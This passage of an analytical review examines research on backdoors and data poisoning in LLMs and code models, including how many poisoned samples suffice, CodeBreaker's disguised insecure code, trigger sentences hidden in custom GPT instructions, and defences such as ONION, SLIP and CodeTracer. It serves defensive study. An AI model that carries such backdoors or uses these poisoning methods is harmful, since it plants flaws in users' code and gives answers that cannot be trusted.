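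The first result suggests that the share of poisoned data matters, but a larger study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reached the opposite conclusion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using poisoned documents to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger. One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

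They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German after a trigger in over 80% of tests once it had seen between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted this equation to the results:

$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

where n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poisoned examples. Success depends strongly on β and only weakly on n. Extending the equation slightly beyond the tested range, an increase in n from 80,000 to 160,000 lowers the attack success rate by at most about two percentage points. Two of CodeBreaker's variants lost half of their insecure suggestions.

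One possible reason is that several lines of working code, which CodeBreaker's backdoor must produce, are harder to learn than gibberish. Anthropic describes the 2025 finding as applying to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Another possible reason is that doubling a sample of GitHub files also doubles the number of programs that do the same task securely, which could weaken the effect of the poisoned examples.

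Later experiments count against this second explanation. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amount of closely matched clean data and found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, not their share. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 poisoned lists of numbers never answered in German when given the trigger. Adding 100,000 similar clean lists to the training data raised the rate to 72.0%. The researchers suggest that without clean examples for contrast, training does not push the model to link the behaviour to the trigger.

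The drop in two variants and the stability of the third could also be partly due to chance. Yan and colleagues report one count for each setting and do not report variation between runs. In *SilentCall*, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

The number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the dataset, but the number needed depends on the task. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports over 80% success with 20 poisoned samples in 300,000. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 for making chatbots comply with harmful requests, and none of the *SilentCall* backdoors worked with fewer than 750. CodeBreaker's 160 files may therefore not work in datasets of every size, and using a larger dataset may not protect the victim.

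### Would programmers accept the suggestions?

Yan and colleagues also watched ten programmers use the models in a lab. The programmers had 5.7 years of experience on average, and six had a background in security. Everyone first used the poisoned model to build part of a web application, and its suggestions contained the cross-site scripting and certificate flaws. They then used a clean model to build a simple chat server. The researchers didn't tell the participants the study was about insecure code.

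Nine of the ten participants accepted at least one of the two poisoned suggestions unchanged. The tenth made small edits but left the flaws in. If these ten were a random sample of programmers, this result would be consistent with a true acceptance rate from about 56% to almost 100%. Even 56% would be a serious problem, although people may check code less carefully in a lab exercise than in a product they are responsible for.

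The comparison with the clean model is much weaker. Yan and colleagues tested acceptance rates of 8 out of 10 for the poisoned model and 7 out of 10 for the clean one, but they don't explain how the 8 relates to the nine people above. They found no significant difference and call the two rates "similar" in their conference slides. But failing to find a difference among ten people doesn't show that there isn't one. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 28 percentage points lower acceptance for the poisoned model to 48 points higher.

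The model, the task and the order all changed together, so more participants alone wouldn't fix this. People might have accepted the web application code because that task was harder to do by hand, or checked the chat server code more carefully because they had already done one task. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed to give some participants the clean model first and to test both models on the same tasks.

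## How well the defences work

The available defences depend on whether the defender is the platform that hosts a customised LLM, a customer who builds on one, or a company that fine-tunes a code model.

### Reviewing instructions on the platform

Zhang and colleagues took 198 real prompts from the GPT Store and added the same backdoor sentence to each, instructing the chatbot to refuse any input that contained the trigger word. They asked four LLMs to find the backdoored prompts, first by judging each prompt as a whole and, in a separate test, by checking whether any single sentence was meant to manipulate the output under certain conditions.

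| Reviewer | Whole prompt: detection rate | Whole prompt: false alarm rate | By sentence: detection rate | By sentence: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 0.641 | 0.470 | 0.697 | 0.132 |
| Mistral | 0.525 | 0.217 | 0.727 | 0.089 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.490 | 0.253 | 1.000 | 0.058 |
| GPT-4 | 0.848 | 0.253 | 1.000 | 0.077 |

Checking sentence by sentence worked better for every model, probably because one bad sentence is easy to overlook in a long prompt. When the researchers asked GPT-4 what a long backdoored prompt was for, it answered that the prompt promoted an AI company. The remaining false alarms may come from harmless conditional instructions. A GPT without a backdoor might well contain a sentence such as "if the user writes in French, answer in French", which has the same form as a backdoor.

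The detection rates are close to a best case, because the researchers assumed the platform already knew the backdoor sentence and that attackers reused it. A score of 1.000 means GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 detected one sentence in 198 settings. They might do worse on a sentence with different wording.

Even with perfect detection, false alarms are a problem when backdoors are rare. If a share π of all GPTs have a backdoor, and the reviewer has detection rate d and false alarm rate f, then

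$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose that 3,000 of 3 million GPTs had a backdoor. At GPT-3.5's sentence-level rates, the platform would find all 3,000 but would also flag about 174,000 harmless GPTs, so only 1.7% of the flags would be right. For half of them to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. A test on 198 prompts can't measure a rate that low, because even with no false alarms in the test, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%.

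Zhang and colleagues seem too pessimistic in concluding that so many false alarms make the method impractical. The check would reduce the number of GPTs needing human review from 3 million to about 177,000, and it could highlight the suspicious sentence for the reviewer. At one minute per flag, the review would take about 2,950 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work for one person. A large company could afford that, and it could start with the most widely used GPTs.

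Newer models seem to be better at detecting backdoors in instructions. In 2026, Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to audit instructions from the older attacks. It flagged word, structure and topic backdoors every time and raised no false alarms on the clean versions. It flagged *BadChain* and *DarkMind*, the two attacks on step-by-step reasoning, in 80% of runs.

The sample was small, however. Chen and colleagues repeated each test five times but don't give the number of instructions. All the rates they report in this test are multiples of 0.2, which is what one instruction per attack would produce. In that case there were at most 25 runs on clean instructions, and even with no false alarms in 25 independent runs, the true false-alarm rate could be about 11%. So the result doesn't show that the base-rate problem has gone away. The same study also found that newer backdoor instructions mostly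 escape this kind of review.

### What a customer can do without seeing the instructions

A customer can ask the chatbot whether it has a backdoor, since the model's input includes its instructions, which the customer can't see. When Chen and colleagues tried this on customised GPTs, the answers exposed the word, structure and topic backdoors every time, and *BadChain* and *DarkMind* in 60% of runs, again without false alarms. The small sample is a problem here too. A "yes" is a good reason to drop the product, but a "no" is weak evidence that it is safe, because the answer comes from the system under suspicion.

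Another option is to filter the inputs. ONION, an older defence, looks for words that make a sentence much harder for a language model to predict. Zhang and colleagues set it to flag the most unusual 10% of words. It detected the trigger word in 96% or 97% of inputs on AGNews, DBPedia and Amazon and in 79% on SST-2, but in only 25% on SMS. Text messages are full of abbreviations and odd spellings, so a two-letter nonsense word may not stand out. Length doesn't explain the gap, because SST-2 sentences are just as short.

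The filter detected structure triggers at rates of only 0.10 to 0.22, since the rewritten sentences consist of ordinary words. It can't detect topic triggers, because the attacker adds nothing to the input. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the filter flags harmless inputs.

They also tried their own defence, in which the customer puts a sentence before every input telling the model to ignore the "Special Instruction" and do only the sentiment task. This lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in most cases, but for GPT-3.5 with a word trigger it fell only from 0.998 to 0.985.

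The test also gave the defence an unrealistic advantage. The researchers themselves had put the heading "Special Instruction" above the backdoor sentence, but a real customer couldn't know what heading the attacker had used, if any. The customer would have to tell the model to ignore its hidden instructions in general, which might also disable the ones that make the product useful.

A further problem with the result for topic triggers is that its baseline conflicts with the paper's main results. Zhang and colleagues write that the defence cut the average ASR from 0.980 to 0.617 on the five models other than GPT-4, using text messages with "legitimate" as the trigger topic and "positive" as the attacker's label. In their main results, the same five models average only 0.626 in that setting before any defence.

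Zhang and colleagues give 0.980 in both the proceedings version and the preprint. They don't seem to have copied it from a neighbouring row, since none of the four text-message settings averages more than 0.925 on these models. If 0.626 is the right starting point, the defence had almost no effect.

### SLIP: scoring phrases instead of judging the text

SLIP, a defence that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, tries to recover the right answer from a backdoored chatbot. They based it on an experiment in which backdoored models rated how strongly a phrase containing the trigger suggested each label. The ratings always fell in the range for the attacker's label, even though the trigger had nothing to do with that label. This makes the trigger an outlier among the phrases in the text, so the model can be asked to discard it.

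The customer adds a fixed set of directions to each input, and the backdoored model works through them:

1. It picks out the words and phrases that matter for the task.
2. It scores each phrase from 0 to 100. The scale has one equal band per label, so with two labels a score below 50 means "negative" and a score of 50 or more means "positive".
3. It averages the scores and drops any phrase that is too far from the average. The model chooses the cut-off itself.
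4. It averages the remaining scores and gives the label for that band.

For example, suppose the model scores "thin plot" at 20, "slow" at 35 and a trigger at 98 in a negative film review. The average is 51, which would make the review positive. The trigger is 47 points from the average and the other two are 31 and 16 points away, so a cut-off of 40 removes only the trigger. The new average is 27.5, which correctly makes the review negative.

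If the review had contained only "thin plot" and the trigger, both would be 39 points from the average, so the model would have no basis for dropping one rather than the other. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that SLIP works less well on short texts.

SLIP was tested on GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude-3, with and without a few worked examples in the directions. Without a defence, the average ASR was 90.2% and clean accuracy was 84.0%. SLIP with worked examples cut the average ASR to 25.13%. The table shows the averages for each attack, in per cent.

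| | ONION | SLIP, no worked examples | SLIP, worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, word trigger | 28.8 | 25.3 | 28.8 |
| ASR, structure trigger | 94.3 | 38.6 | 50.6 |
| ASR, topic trigger | 80.3 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| ASR, *BadChain* | 23.3 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| ASR, all attacks | 54.5 | 21.1 | 25.1 |
| Clean accuracy | 79.9 | 75.3 | 87.2 |

Results vary widely around the overall average, depending on the type of backdoor. SLIP nearly eliminates topic backdoors, which no input filter can detect. The version with worked examples is no better than ONION against word triggers, and structure triggers still succeed about half the time. Wu and colleagues blame the rewriting tool, which shortens the texts and leaves fewer phrases to score. Another possible reason is that the model can't easily drop a sentence structure from a list of phrases.

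The version without worked examples stops slightly more attacks but gets about a quarter of ordinary inputs wrong, so a customer would probably prefer the version with examples.

Wu and colleagues also used Amazon reviews to test how much each part of SLIP contributes. Picking out phrases without scoring them left an average ASR of 53.3%, and adding the scores reduced it to 29.1%. They say they ran this test on DeepSeek-V3, but the figures without a defence are identical to those for GPT-3.5 in their main results, so the total improvement they report, from 84.0% to 29.1%, seems to compare two different models.

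SLIP needs a fixed list of labels, so it works for classification and multiple-choice questions but not for summaries or conversation. This requirement also makes it less useful, because a customer who can write the labels, a few examples and a scoring procedure has already written most of a classifier. For a simple labelling task, it may be easier and safer to send the text to an ordinary LLM with no hidden instructions.

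### Filtering code before training

A company that trains a code model can inspect its training files, but CodeBreaker's poisoned files are hard to tell from ordinary ones. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of finding them. One was the static analysis tool CodeQL and another was an LLM. The other two run each file through the code model, record the model's internal activity and sort the files into groups. The aim is for the poisoned files to end up together. The table gives the share of poisoned files that each method missed for the cross-site scripting flaw. It also includes SIMPLE, the older attack that leaves its insecure code in plain view, for comparison.

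| Method | SIMPLE | CodeBreaker, static-analysis variant | CodeBreaker, GPT-4 variant | CodeBreaker, ChatGPT variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 53% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| LLM | 77% | 85% | 67% | 64% |
| K-means clustering | 73% | 83% | 77% | 82% |
| Spectral clustering | 91% | 88% | 87% | 55% |

Clustering fails because a poisoned file is mostly a copy of a normal program, and the few lines that differ don't change the model's activity enough to separate the poisoned file from clean ones.

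The first two rows probably understate what a careful company could detect. CodeQL missed half of SIMPLE's files and the LLM missed three quarters, but a single Semgrep rule found every such file when Aghakhani and colleagues rebuilt that attack. Yan and colleagues also report that GPT-4 fully detects SIMPLE's insecure code. The LLM may have done worse here because it had to judge whole files instead of short passages. Gao and colleagues give no false alarm rates for these four methods, so it is unclear how many clean files the methods would remove.

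Another obvious defence is to remove near-duplicates, since CodeBreaker's 140 insecure files are seven copies each of 20 programs. A filter that kept one copy of each program would leave 20 files, which might still be enough for the attack to work. Gao and colleagues used 20 poisoned files per CodeBreaker variant, and the poisoned models produced the attacker's code on 41% to 79% of test prompts. These rates are hard to compare with the original ones because the two teams counted success differently.

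A company can also try to repair the model after training. Fine-pruning switches off the parts of a model that are inactive on clean inputs, where a backdoor may be stored, and then trains the model a little more on clean data. This requires code that the company knows is clean, which is hard to get if it can't recognise poisoned files.

All of CodeBreaker's scanner tests check whether code is vulnerable, because its threat model assumes the victim looks for vulnerabilities. A victim could instead ask an LLM whether the code is disguised. The attack is more exposed to this check, since heavier disguise helps hide the flaw but makes the code look stranger. The drawback is that honest programmers sometimes write strange code too. One example is GPT-4's false alarms on harmless snippets, which Yan and colleagues treat as a limitation of GPT-4 as a scanner.

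But the researchers chose those snippets because they contained Python features found in the disguised code, so the result doesn't give the false alarm rate for ordinary code, which depends on how common those features are. If 1% of 80,000 training files used them, a company would lose little by discarding all 800. False alarms do much less harm here than in the GPT Store, where each one affects a developer who has done nothing wrong. They would be more of a nuisance in a scanner that checks suggestions while a programmer is working.

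### Tracing a bad suggestion back to its source

CodeTracer, which Gao and colleagues propose, is used after an attack has succeeded. When someone reports an insecure suggestion, the company uses CodeTracer to find the training files that caused it. This requires the training files, the reported suggestion and the unfinished program that led to it. The company doesn't need to know the trigger or to have kept any records from training.

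First, an LLM (GPT-4.1 by default) writes a "fingerprint", a structured description of the flaw. It covers the type of flaw, what the code does, other ways to write the same thing and the insecure passage.

Next, CodeTracer narrows the search. It splits each training file d into functions d₁, d₂ and so on, and a smaller model f turns each function into a list of numbers that represents its content. The file's score is its best match with the insecure passage c:

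$$H(c, d) = \max_i \; \text{sim}\big(f(c), f(d_i)\big)$$

Taking the best match rather than the average keeps a short insecure function from being overlooked in a long file. In the last step, the LLM compares each of the 500 highest-scoring files with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on eight attacks and the three flaws from the CodeBreaker paper, with 80,000 clean files in each training set. It missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, and at most 1% of CodeBreaker's. None of ten other tracing methods missed less than 17%. Without the traced files, the attacks succeeded on at most 3% of prompts. Leaving out or simplifying any one of CodeTracer's three steps raised the share of CodeBreaker files missed to between 32% and 57%. Two attacks designed to defeat CodeTracer raised the share of missed files to only 5%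 and 2%.

The false alarm rate rounds to 0.00, but the base-rate problem applies here as well. In the CodeBreaker tests, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 32 to 72 clean files while looking for 20 poisoned ones, so about 22% to 38% of its flags were right. This is much less serious than in the GPT Store, because there were fewer than 100 flagged files and a person could read them all in a day or two. Some of the false alarms may be useful, because ordinary programmers also disable certificate checks and a company would probably want to remove those files too.

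CodeTracer also worked with 8 million clean files, where it missed at most 2% of the poisoned ones. It reportedly takes 47 seconds and costs $0.33 per suggestion. That price works out to less than a tenth of a cent for each of the 500 comparisons, which seems low for an LLM that has to read a whole program each time.

CodeTracer could miss some poisoned files because it passes at most 500 files to its last step and can't flag more than that. Gao and colleagues tested up to 320 poisoned files for most attacks, but the agent backdoors in *SilentCall* needed at least 750 examples. A company doesn't know how many poisoned files it has, so it would be wise to repeat the search with a higher limit whenever a large share of the 500 turn out to be poisoned.

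CodeTracer's biggest weakness is that someone must first notice the insecure suggestion. In the tests, the researchers supplied 100 suggestions they already knew were malicious. CodeBreaker's disguised code is hard to notice, and none of the programmers in Yan and colleagues' lab study removed the flaws. The first report might therefore come only after someone has exploited the flaw in a finished product.

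An attacker could also invent a false report to get a company to delete good training files, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a person check each report before the search begins.
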